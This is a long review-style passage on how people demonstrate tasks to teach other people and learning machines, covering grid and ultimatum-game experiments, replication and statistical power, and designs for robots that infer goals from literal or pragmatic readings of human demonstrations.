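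Many answers responded to something the robot had just done, such as missing the box or taking unnecessary steps. People also considered its progress. The same clumsy push could seem like a failure to someone thinking about the task and an improvement to someone who remembered the previous clip. They proposed five kinds of help:

- praising or punishing what the robot did
- correcting a particular movement
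- demonstrating the task
- giving the robot information, such as a map of the room
- leaving it alone

People in this study said how they would teach but didn't teach anything, so the study can't show whether they would really have left a struggling robot alone. Some of their suggestions also didn't suit the learner. The cleaning robot used a standard method that builds a table of how good each move is from the rewards that follow it, and this method can't read a map.

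To adapt to a robot like this, people would need some idea of how it learns. To study this, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, first interviewed 9 people who were watching a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake. They sorted some of the comments into four themes. Fifty were about how the character made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and only 18 about how it learned. One person thought the character wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of its rewards.

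People described the character much as they would a person who remembers, realises and thinks things over. The set-up encouraged this, because the character looked human and the interviewers asked what was going on in its "brain". The researchers then switched to plainer robots and collected 816 written answers from 34 people. The 2026 paper reports the teaching ideas of the same 34 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Both record only what people say about robots, not how they would act on it.

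People's mistaken ideas about how a robot learns can affect how they teach it. For example, when people gave treats to cartoon dogs, the treats carried a message that a learner would miss if it simply collected rewards.

### Choices that train an AI

Many systems learn from people's everyday choices, such as which videos they watch. Someone who knows this can change what she chooses to influence the system, without demonstrating anything in the usual sense.

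Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people change their behaviour when they know it will train an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would play against in a later session. The others heard nothing about training.

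The first experiment included 213 people. The second included about 335 and added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other participants would encounter. The table shows how much less often people accepted offers when they were training an AI. The differences are standardised and were calculated from the published tests.

| Who would meet the AI | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
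|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 0.36 | No detectable difference |
| The participant (second experiment) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other people only (second experiment) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

These effects are moderate. The drop for fair offers came mainly from offers of $4, so some people training an AI seem to have set a higher standard for fairness. Whether they or other people would face the AI later made no detectable difference.

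Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make an AI fair, but their participants gave up very little. Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer would cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen. With 24 rounds, each such rejection cost about 0.6 of a cent on average. The researchers suggest that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

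The difference could also be an audience effect. In every round, people who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", while the other group saw neither. Some participants may have wanted to look principled, without thinking about what the AI would learn. A third group that saw the webcam but was told that their answers would not be used for training would help separate the two explanations.

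All participants responded to offers from both people and an AI, and accepted them about equally often, so a different attitude towards AI opponents can't explain the result. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, however, reports that participants in several economic games more often made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. That finding concerns how people treat an AI they are playing with, whereas Treiman and colleagues' main result concerns what people do when an AI is learning from them.

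The same team reported five more studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). People again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI. According to WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, the results were similar when participants heard that nobody in the study would meet the AI. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train one.

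The researchers interpret this as a habit. But people continued when there was no learner left, which is also a reason to doubt that they were thinking much about the learner. Kool acknowledges this doubt in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, saying the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The team did not ask participants about their motives.

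In a later set of three experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI would instead learn to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should now accept unfair offers, because she would get the money straight away and the AI would learn to accept unfair offers from her later. If it learned to accept $2, for example, she could keep $8. But people rejected unfair offers here too.

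Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, and don't work out what would benefit them. Rejecting the offers could be deliberate if people want the AI to stand up to unfair treatment, even from them. But people behaved similarly in both situations, which suggests that they demonstrate what they think is right without paying much attention to how this particular learner will use it.

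In the 2023 experiments, the researchers never told participants how the AI would learn, so participants had little basis for adapting their behaviour to it. The AI might have learned to copy people's sense of fairness, or to find the lowest offer they would accept. Treiman and colleagues expect that people who know the AI's aim will adjust to it, for example by rejecting more offers if the aim is to maximise its own earnings. Researchers could test whether people adapt to a machine the way 5-year-olds adapted to Elmo by telling different groups that the AI has different aims.

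## Replication, and teaching outside the laboratory

The claim that adults change their behaviour when they demonstrate a task is based on a few experiments, so it matters whether other researchers would get the same results. A direct replication repeats an experiment with new people and keeps the materials, instructions and measures as close to the original as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different task. Ecological validity is how closely an experiment resembles the situations it is supposed to explain.

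No other research group appears to have published a direct replication of the grid experiments, although the 2021 paper in which Ho and colleagues report two of them has 27 citations in the Scopus database of academic literature. Other work on teaching has been replicated. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, ran a preregistered direct replication of a 1978 tutoring experiment by Wood and colleagues. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the effect of social context on learning*, repeated a 2007 experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum that is closer to the grid tasks. But that experiment tested how people learn from examples, so repeating it can't show whether demonstrators change what they do.

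### One group of demonstrators in four papers

The same 58 people steered a marker across the grid of coloured tiles in all four papers below, so together the papers provide less evidence than four studies with separate participants would.

| Paper | Human demonstrators | Human learners |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2016 | 59 with three goals, 58 with coloured tiles | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2018 | The same 58 | 1,856 with coloured tiles |
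| Milli and Dragan, 2019 | The coloured-tile data again | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2021 | The same 58, and 80 with jumper tiles | Apparently the same 1,856, and 320 with jumper tiles |

The 2018 and 2019 papers state that they reuse the 2016 data. The 2021 paper presents the coloured tiles as its Experiment 1a and describes the earlier papers in a note as preliminary versions. It almost certainly uses the same data, since the 2016 and 2021 papers both report recruiting 60 people and leaving out 2 because of missing data, and the 2018 and 2021 papers both count 464 recordings.

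Milli and Dragan report that the showing model better described 70.0 per cent of the people told to show, and that the doing model better described 89.7 per cent of the others. Those percentages fit 21 of 30 people and 26 of 29, a total of 59, which differs slightly from Ho and colleagues' total. Milli and Dragan may have included someone whom Ho and colleagues left out.

Altogether, the grid experiments tested 197 different demonstrators and about 2,200 learners. Analysing the same people again is still useful, since it can expose a statistical mistake or a result that depends on one particular measure. But it can't show whether the researchers happened to recruit 29 unusually keen teachers.

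### Testing the idea with other tasks

The jumper experiment is a conceptual replication by the original team. It used new people and a different kind of lesson, and it charged demonstrators for each step. People again changed their behaviour to teach, and learners again benefited. Two other findings did not replicate. With the jumpers, telling learners that someone was teaching them made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Ho and colleagues also fitted a model to each person, which includes a setting for how much the demonstrator thinks ordinary actions reveal to a learner. On the coloured tiles this setting was higher for people who were showing (p < .05), but with the jumpers it was not significantly higher (p = .33).

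Among adults teaching adults, the best support from a separate group is the xylophone experiment by McEllin and colleagues. Players made larger movements for a learner than when they played alone, but only 12 pairs took part. In the 2020 object game, Sumers and colleagues found no clear sign that demonstrators did more than play well. Ho worked on that study, so it is not fully independent of the grid work, but its publication is some reassurance that this overlapping group of researchers doesn't publish only successes.

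Failed conceptual replications are hard to interpret. The object game may have allowed too little time or need for detours, in which case its result would not count against the original finding. A failed direct replication would be harder to attribute to a difference in the task.

Ho and colleagues also applied their model to three published experiments with infants and children. Two were the experiments with the forehead-operated lamp and the magnetic block. In the third, by Hernik and Csibra, infants watched someone place an upside-down flowerpot over a banana, which came out peeled. They later looked longer when the same pot seemed to have the opposite effect. Their surprise lasted throughout testing if the demonstrator had addressed them, but faded after the first round if she had not.

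These results come from other laboratories, so they are independent data. But the experimenters scripted every demonstration, so the results are evidence only about how learners interpret what they see. Ho and colleagues also knew the findings when they built models of them, though they checked that the overall patterns held across a range of settings.

### What 29 people per group can detect

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. The table shows the power of a simple comparison between two groups of 29, the size of the coloured-tile groups, at the usual threshold of p < .05.

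| True standardised difference | Chance of a significant result with 29 per group | People needed per group for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 17 |

Experiments with groups of this size had a good chance of detecting the differences in people's routes across the coloured tiles, which were about 0.7 or more in the 2016 analysis. But they would miss a moderate difference of 0.5 more than half the time. So although the researchers report that the two groups earned similar numbers of points, there could still be a small or moderate difference.

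Low power also inflates the results that reach significance. With 29 people per group, an observed difference must be at least 0.53 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.5, the average observed difference in experiments that passed this threshold would be about 0.73. An observed difference of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 1.3. The evidence that people changed their routes is strong, because several measures agree and no random shuffle of the participants matched the real difference in model fit, but the size of the change is much less certain.

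Comparing two effects requires far more people than detecting one. Ho and colleagues report that two of their model's settings were correlated among people who were showing (r = .50) but not among people who were doing (r = .27, p = .16), and take this as a sign that the two are linked in teaching. But with 29 people in each group, the two correlations are not significantly different (p is about .33). Similarly, if researchers ran the coloured-tiles experiment in two countries with 29 people in each of the four groups, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the effect of showing only if that effect were a full standard deviation larger in one country.

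A direct replication should therefore allow for the possibility that the published differences are too large. If the true difference is half of 0.8, about 100 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At the original pay rates, 200 participants would earn less than $1,500 in total, even if they all played perfectly. The materials, data and code are online, so the main obstacle is probably that researchers get little credit for direct replications.

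### Six ways the grid differs from ordinary teaching

Even a successful replication would apply only to people in the same situation. In the coloured-tile task, the doing group read which colours were safe. The showing group read the same sentence with the words "Show your partner that" in front of it. This wording may produce a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, and it probably makes showing look more common than it would be without a prompt. But nobody told participants to zigzag, loop or jump over red tiles, so the instruction explains why they made an effort better than it explains what they did.

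Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum game comes closer to leaving out the prompt. They told people that their answers would train an AI but didn't ask them to teach it anything, and people still rejected more unfair offers. However, the picture of a webcam in every round may itself have been a prompt. In the grid task, researchers could tell participants only that another person will see their route and will later need to cross a different grid, and let them decide whether to help.

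Demonstrators were also paid for their partner's success. On the coloured tiles, a partner who earned the full 10 points added 20 cents to the demonstrator's bonus. This should increase showing compared with situations where nobody gains from teaching. But 20 cents may be a weak incentive compared with that of a parent who badly wants her child to stop touching the stove, so the experiment could also underestimate how much people show outside the laboratory. The 2020 object game suggests that payment alone isn't enough to produce detours.

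The effect of having no live learner is harder to judge. The demonstrators never met a partner, and their bonuses were calculated as if the partner were perfect. Participants who doubted that anyone would see their moves had less reason to teach, which would make the difference between the groups too small. Those who believed a partner would see them still couldn't tell when the partner had understood, so they may have repeated themselves more than necessary.

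The parents in van Schaik and colleagues' study, by contrast, probably repeated their demonstrations largely because their infants failed. Someone who never sees the learner can't respond to failure this way, so we can learn little from the grid about how long people keep demonstrating.

People almost certainly show more because detours carry little penalty. The jumper experiment partly addresses this by penalizing steps and landings on red, but the lesson was worth so much more than the penalties that teaching was still worthwhile.

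In all three grid experiments, the researchers told demonstrators the reward function. Outside the laboratory, a cook may not know which of her habits keep the food safe, and she may never have thought about what a beginner would get wrong. Showing is probably less frequent and less accurate when people have to work these things out themselves.

Aboody and colleagues' block task illustrates the second difficulty, because the teachers knew the rule but overlooked many of the other rules their learners had in mind. The ultimatum game addresses the first, because people acted on their own sense of fairness instead of a list of values from the researchers. This is more realistic, but without a list, nobody can check whether people's choices accurately showed what they wanted.

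Finally, the participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who come mostly from a few countries. Some will have played many games for points and may find it easy to imagine what a stranger would learn from a moving marker. Others hurry to finish, which adds noise and hides differences. The sample could therefore overstate or understate how differently people demonstrate when they teach. Studies of parents and children cover other groups but use other tasks, so they can't show whether people from another society would behave differently on the same grid.

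Of these six features, the prompt, the small loss from taking a detour and the ready-made reward function most clearly favour showing. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many adults can plan a demonstration around what it will reveal, but we can't infer much from them about how often adults do this.

### Showing in daily life

Studies of parents and infants are closer to ordinary teaching than tasks where people move a marker on a grid, but most of them don't show whether people demonstrate unprompted either. Brand, Przednowek and van Schaik, each with colleagues, asked parents to demonstrate objects, so their results show only how parents demonstrate when asked. At home, a parent might let the baby play with the objects without demonstrating them.

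Anthropologists have long disagreed about how common deliberate teaching is in small communities, partly because they define teaching differently. A woman weaving beside her daughter might work at her usual speed and tolerate being watched. She might turn the loom to give her daughter a better view, or save an easy section for when the girl is free. Or she might slow down and exaggerate the difficult movement. A broad definition counts all of these as teaching. Only the last clearly meets Gärdenfors's four criteria, because he requires the demonstrator to slow down and exaggerate some actions.

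A weaver who turns the loom so that a learner can see is still showing, but this would not be detectable in the weaver's hand movements. The grid experiments miss this kind of showing because they measure only which route people take. They may therefore overestimate how often people take informative detours and underestimate how often people arrange for a learner to see something useful.

Brandl and colleagues describe in their review how Quechua caregivers demonstrate silently, which suggests that people demonstrate without a researcher asking them to. But we can't tell from this whether the caregivers move differently when a child is learning from them, because silent demonstration could mean slow, exaggerated work or ordinary work that a child is allowed to watch.

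An adult can choose a clear moment or a good angle for a demonstration without smiling or making eye contact. According to Shneidman and colleagues, Yucatec Mayan parents seldom direct such cues at their children. Researchers who look only for the signals common among Western families could therefore miss much of the teaching that happens elsewhere.

Demonstration is an established way to teach sport and craft, as Sumers and colleagues point out for music, dance, cooking and medical training. An apprentice or pupil has usually come to learn, so the expert needs less prompting to teach than a stranger online does. But the task limits what the expert can change. A dancer can perform a step at half speed, but a juggler can't slow down the balls, so she has to start with one ball or move her empty hands through the pattern. A surgeon may only be able to pause and make sure the trainee can see.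 Researchers measuring showing in these settings can't rely on a single sign such as slowness, and they need to know how the expert works when nobody is learning.

Field observation often lacks a comparison with how the same person acts when not teaching. An observer who sees a potter pause in front of an apprentice can't tell whether she paused to teach or always pauses there. The observer's presence can also change her behaviour, since people may teach more when they know a researcher is interested in teaching.

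A better design would record the same person doing the same routine task in three situations: alone, near a child who hasn't learned it, and near a child who has. If she changes what she does only for the child who hasn't learned it, an audience effect is an unlikely explanation. The study of macaque mothers flossing their teeth compared only two situations, with an infant nearby and with no other animal nearby. In human households, people could wear a small camera for weeks, which could capture all three situations and would give them time to forget about the researchers.

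Such recordings would also measure how often people do a task in front of a learner without demonstrating it, which affects what the learner should conclude from an odd extra movement. Suppose a child watches his mother do 100 household tasks, and she is demonstrating 2 of them. If an odd extra movement is ten times as likely when she is demonstrating as when she is not, the chance that any such movement is meant for him is only about 17 per cent. If she were demonstrating half of the tasks, it would be about 91 per cent.

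## What the evidence means for machines that learn goals from people

Designers of a household robot have to decide what it should infer when its owner makes an odd extra movement. She might be teaching it something, following a habit or doing something she enjoys.

Researchers often study this choice with an assistance model, in which a machine serves a person whose reward function it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game for a human and a robot. Both score points according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot has to learn it from her actions, and she benefits if it learns quickly because it can then help her more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way for her to act alone is not the best way to act in this game. For example, someone who wants help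 making soup might do well to start with the ingredient that only soup needs, even if she would normally leave it until last.

### The argument for pragmatic machines

If people gain by showing a machine what they want, it seems sensible to build machines that expect to be shown. The argument has three steps:

1. People who know that a machine is learning from them will show it what they want.
2. They will do so in the way that the model of showing describes.
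3. A machine that assumes this will infer their goals better than one that assumes they are only doing the task.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) makes this case with a simulated kitchen, where a robot helps a person cook without knowing which meal she wants. In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. At her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it learns too little from her waiting and the meal fails. She does the same things in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

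Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal with four possible recipes. The simulated person chose better actions more often than worse ones, and a higher setting made her choices less random.

| How reliably the person chooses well | Literal robot, person doing the task | Pragmatic robot, person showing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Setting of 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
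| Setting of 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but both the person and the robot change from one column to the other, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the person showing and how much from the robot expecting it. The table also leaves out the case that should worry a designer most, in which the robot expects showing but the person is only doing the task.

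The human evidence for the argument is uneven. People exaggerated their movements for robots that only appeared to learn, and rejected unfair offers more often when they thought an AI was learning from their choices. But most demonstrators in the object game simply played well, even though their bonus depended on the learner. The people who took detours across the coloured tiles thought they were teaching another person, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how they would teach a machine.

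There is more reason to doubt that people demonstrate as the model describes. Teachers of the block machine overlooked many of the rules their learners had in mind, and people teaching a robot which objects were graspable used about four times as many examples as it needed. In the grid task, adults who were told that the demonstrator was teaching became only slightly more accurate, if at all. A machine might do better because it can apply the model exactly.

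### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when a machine has the wrong model of a person, which they call misspecification. A literal machine makes this mistake with someone who is showing, and a pragmatic machine makes it with someone who is only doing the task.

They prove that the first of these pairs does at least as well as the second. Let *U* be the average payoff that a person and a machine achieve together, such as the points they earn or the accuracy of the machine's inference.

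1. A person who shows does at least as well with a literal machine as one who only does the task: *U*(showing, literal) ≥ *U*(doing, literal).
2. A literal machine is the best possible partner for someone who is only doing the task, so *U*(doing, literal) ≥ *U*(doing, pragmatic).
3. Therefore *U*(showing, literal) ≥ *U*(doing, pragmatic).

The proof doesn't depend on the details of the task, but it needs several assumptions. The person and the machine must have the same goal. People don't have to be perfect teachers, but with a literal machine, showing must work at least as well as doing. This assumption could fail if the machine mistook a detour for something the person enjoyed. The machine must also respond as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and people who are only doing the task must behave as the literal machine assumes.

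The example of the person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass illustrates how large these differences are. Both learners give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so comparing them requires a log score, which also measures confidence. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the truth, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative.

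Suppose the person is showing, with α equal to 1, and the machine is pragmatic. Half the time the grass is forbidden. She then takes the pavement, and the machine gives the truth a probability of 4/5. If the grass is allowed, she walks on it three times out of four, which makes the machine certain of the truth. Otherwise she takes the pavement, and the machine gives the truth only 1/5. The average score is

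$$\tfrac12 \ln\tfrac45 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 \ln 1 + \tfrac14 \ln\tfrac15\right) \approx -0.31$$

The same calculation gives the other three scores.

| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Person showing | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Person doing the task | −0.48 | −0.51 |

The theorem compares −0.34 with −0.51. Most of that gap comes from the person, because someone who is showing gives either machine better evidence. A designer usually can't choose the person, so it is more useful to compare the two machines within each row. The pragmatic machine does about 0.03 better than the other if the person is showing and about 0.04 worse if she isn't. In this example, the pragmatic machine is the better choice if more than about 57 per cent of people show.

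Which machine to build therefore depends on how many people demonstrate in order to teach and on how serious each kind of mistake would be, and the theorem doesn't settle either.

A machine that wrongly expects teaching can do much worse than this table shows. Milli and Dragan's illustration assumes a person who always walks on the grass when it is allowed. If a pragmatic machine expects this and sees her on the pavement, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If she was only doing the task, it will be certain of something false a quarter of the time, and its average log score will be minus infinity. A machine that expects more skilful teaching can make worse errors when the person isn't teaching.

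### Real people, simulated machines

Milli and Dragan then tested the machines on the routes that people had taken across the coloured tiles. They built both machines from the planning model that Ho and colleagues published in 2018, using the settings that best matched people's demonstrations. Each machine took a route as input, calculated how likely each of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was, and chose the most likely one.

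The literal machine was most accurate with people who were showing how to do the task. The pragmatic machine was slightly less accurate with the same people, but the difference was not significant. Both did worse with people who were only doing the task, and there the pragmatic machine did worse than the literal one. Milli and Dragan chart these accuracies but don't give the exact figures.

So the pragmatic machine had no detectable advantage even with people who were trying to teach, the situation it was designed for. This is the most direct evidence against the third step of the argument. It is stronger than an ordinary null result because the machine used settings chosen to resemble these same demonstrations, and a designer who had never seen them would probably have done worse.

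The showing group produced fewer than 250 routes, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. It also couldn't test whether the literal machine would wrongly infer from people's loops that a colour was worth points, because its model allowed colours to be only safe or dangerous.

The result is puzzling because the pragmatic machine beat the literal one when Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the showing model. In those simulations its accuracy was close to 100 per cent. Something about how real people teach must have removed its advantage.

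### Do people differ in how much they teach?

Milli and Dragan argued that this happened because some people in the showing group were not really showing. The doing model fitted 30 per cent of that group better than the showing model did. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person, at every step, follows the showing model with some probability and the doing model otherwise. For the group as a whole, a probability of one half fitted best, but even 1 per cent or 99 per cent fitted far better than either model alone. This is probably because a single step to which a model gives almost no probability can ruin its fit to a whole route, and mixing in a little of the other model prevents this. The mixture's good fit is therefore weak evidence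 that people switch between showing and doing from one step to the next.

The best value also varied a lot between people, with some clustering towards each end. The pragmatic machine was right 97 per cent of the time when everyone in the simulation mixed the two styles equally, but 90 per cent of the time with the values estimated for each person.

Differences between people therefore make a pragmatic machine's task harder, but they explain only part of the puzzle. Milli and Dragan point out that a machine with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real demonstrators must also have departed from the model in other ways, but the researchers don't know how.

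Omissions by demonstrators are one plausible cause of the pragmatic machine's extra errors. If a demonstrator didn't think of the blue tiles, or got tired of making detours, the omission will mislead a pragmatic machine more than a literal one. Researchers could use the existing routes to check whether the extra errors are mainly about safe colours that nobody visited.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

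Milli and Dragan found that letting the machine estimate how much each person is teaching, to allow for variation between people, made no difference. When they gave the pragmatic machine the mixture model, which predicted people's moves much better, it inferred the colours no more accurately.

A model that is better at predicting what people do can even be worse for working out what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, retold here with food. A cook wants either soup or salad, and the machine sees which tool she picks up first. It has no reason to favour either dish beforehand. Nine meals go as follows:

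| | Pot | Knife | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model correctly predicts that a cook making salad picks up the knife a third of the time and the bowl two thirds of the time. A second model reverses these probabilities. Both models are accurate when the cook makes soup. Overall, the first model assigns the cook's actual choices four times the probability that the second does.

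But only the knife leaves any doubt about the meal. In the accurate model, she is equally likely to pick it up for soup and for salad, so the model gives the correct meal a probability of 1/2 each of the three times she does, or 1/8 (0.125) for all three together. The rival model gives salad a probability of 2/3 whenever she picks up the knife. Salad is correct two of the three times, so the combined probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15. The rival therefore infers her meals slightly better, even though it predicts her actions less accurately.

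In this example, the rival model succeeds by luck. The machine treated salad and soup as equally common when salad was twice as common, and the rival model's error about the knife cancels that error. A machine given the correct frequency of each dish would do better with the accurate model.

That can't be what happened on the coloured tiles, where all eight combinations really were equally common. But a model can also predict actions better without inferring goals better, because a prediction score covers everything people do, including their habit of walking in straight lines or pausing to loop. Much of this behaviour doesn't help distinguish one goal from another. A model can improve its score by capturing such habits while still misjudging the few steps that do.

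Designers could instead choose the model that gives people's true goals the highest probability. Milli and Dragan suggest this but warn that the calculation is harder, because it must include every possible goal each time the machine adjusts the model. This method also requires demonstrations by people whose goals the designers already know.

### Goals that a literal machine can't learn in time

The early simulations showed that pragmatic machines could work well in principle, but Milli and Dragan's reanalysis showed that the advantage might disappear with real people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have since replied, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, with an example in which a literal robot leaves the person no way to get what she wants.

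A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. She may want a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Someone who is only doing the task must place her block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, either position is equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2. After she places her block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

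$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

This is still less than half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have placed the last one at the side and completed the same shape. In this example, however carefully the person chooses, she can never get the wide shape from a literal robot that initially gives it a probability below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

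A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall". Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting at the top, and if she follows this convention, she and the robot always build the right shape.

What happens if she doesn't? The following figures are calculated for the same starting probability of 0.2.

| | Literal robot builds the right shape | Pragmatic robot builds the right shape |
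|---|---|---|
| Person showing | 80% | 100% |
| Person doing the task | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to place her block at the side. It is the better choice overall only if more than half of people follow the code. That threshold rises to about 98 per cent if the wide shape is much rarer, with a starting probability of 0.01.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots have an advantage even if their model of the person is wrong. They respond more strongly to the person's actions, which gives her more control over the result. If she gets a wide shape from a pragmatic robot by mistake, she can learn to start at the top next time, but if a literal robot keeps giving her the tall shape, no move would help.

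This is a good reply to a theorem about average payoffs that treats people's behaviour as fixed. But it depends on people discovering the code, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac present only proofs and calculations, with no human participants. The person in their model also has a subtle reason to start at the top. A literal robot that never made mistakes would finish the tall shape whether she started at the top or the side. She prefers the top only because she imagines a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and expects it to make fewer if she starts there. At the level of randomness used in their charts, she would expect about 1.8 out of 2 points from starting at the top and 1.3 from starting at the side.

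An experiment could test the reply by having people build many shapes with each kind of robot, without telling them how the robot interprets their actions. If control matters as much as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest, people should do worse with the pragmatic robot at first but better with it by the end.

Codes of this kind also have to be possible and easy to guess. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. The opposite pairing would work just as well if both sides expected it, so the robot needs to use the one people find natural. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) notes that Fisac and colleagues' approach, which chooses the best action for each goal separately, may not give every goal its own signal. If the same move is best for two goals, even a perfect pragmatic machine can't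 tell from that move which goal the person has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method checks for this and reports when it can't find a separate, free signal for each goal.

### Choosing a design

Staying literal is the simplest option, and Milli and Dragan's results favour it. It is suitable when people give many demonstrations, because a literal machine's uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is less suitable when the machine has to act after a single move, as in the block game, or when it might mistake a detour for a preference.

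A literal machine can also improve without assuming anything about teaching. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, for example, trained a self-testing learner to recognise its own goals. After 100 demonstrations per goal by a demonstrator who was only doing the task, it could reach 85 per cent of its goals, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary learner. In their earlier simulation, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), the best pairing was again a learner of this kind with a tutor who was showing.

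A machine could also allow for both possibilities. On the grass, a machine that assigns equal probability to doing and showing would score about −0.32 with someone who is showing and −0.48 with someone who isn't. In either case, it loses less than 0.01 compared with a machine that starts with the correct assumption about the person. But this approach covers only the two kinds of person that the designers thought of. The mixture model took much the same approach, and it didn't help with real demonstrations.

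Hedging about whether a person is teaching also works better if the machine estimates how often its owner teaches and assigns a higher probability to teaching when she says "watch this".

A machine that is unsure can also ask. Fisac and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the cook can't or won't say what she wants, but in many kitchens asking would be the easiest solution. In the block game, suppose half of people follow the code and the robot again gives the wide shape a starting probability of 0.2. When someone places a block at the side, the two shapes become equally likely. The right shape earns 2 points and the wrong one earns none, so a guess earns 1 point on average. Asking is worthwhile if the time and annoyance take away less than 1 point. The robot would need to ask only when the block is at the side, which happens 40 per cent of the time, because a block on top identifies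 the shape.

Finally, designers can make the machine easier to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler machines may have an advantage here, because people can more easily predict what such a machine will infer. In the grass example, someone teaching a literal machine raises the average score from −0.34 to −0.20 if she learns to walk on the grass every time it is allowed. Making the machine pragmatic without changing her behaviour raises it only to −0.31. Both changes together would give −0.11, but the gain from her better teaching doesn't depend on the machine making the right assumption about her.

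Some evidence from human studies suggests that this is practical. People who read advice on where to start a route were several times as likely to give a robot the best possible demonstrations. A machine could also display its current guess, such as "I think the grass is forbidden", while the person is still teaching. They could then correct the mistake by stepping onto the grass, without working out in advance how the machine would interpret their walk.
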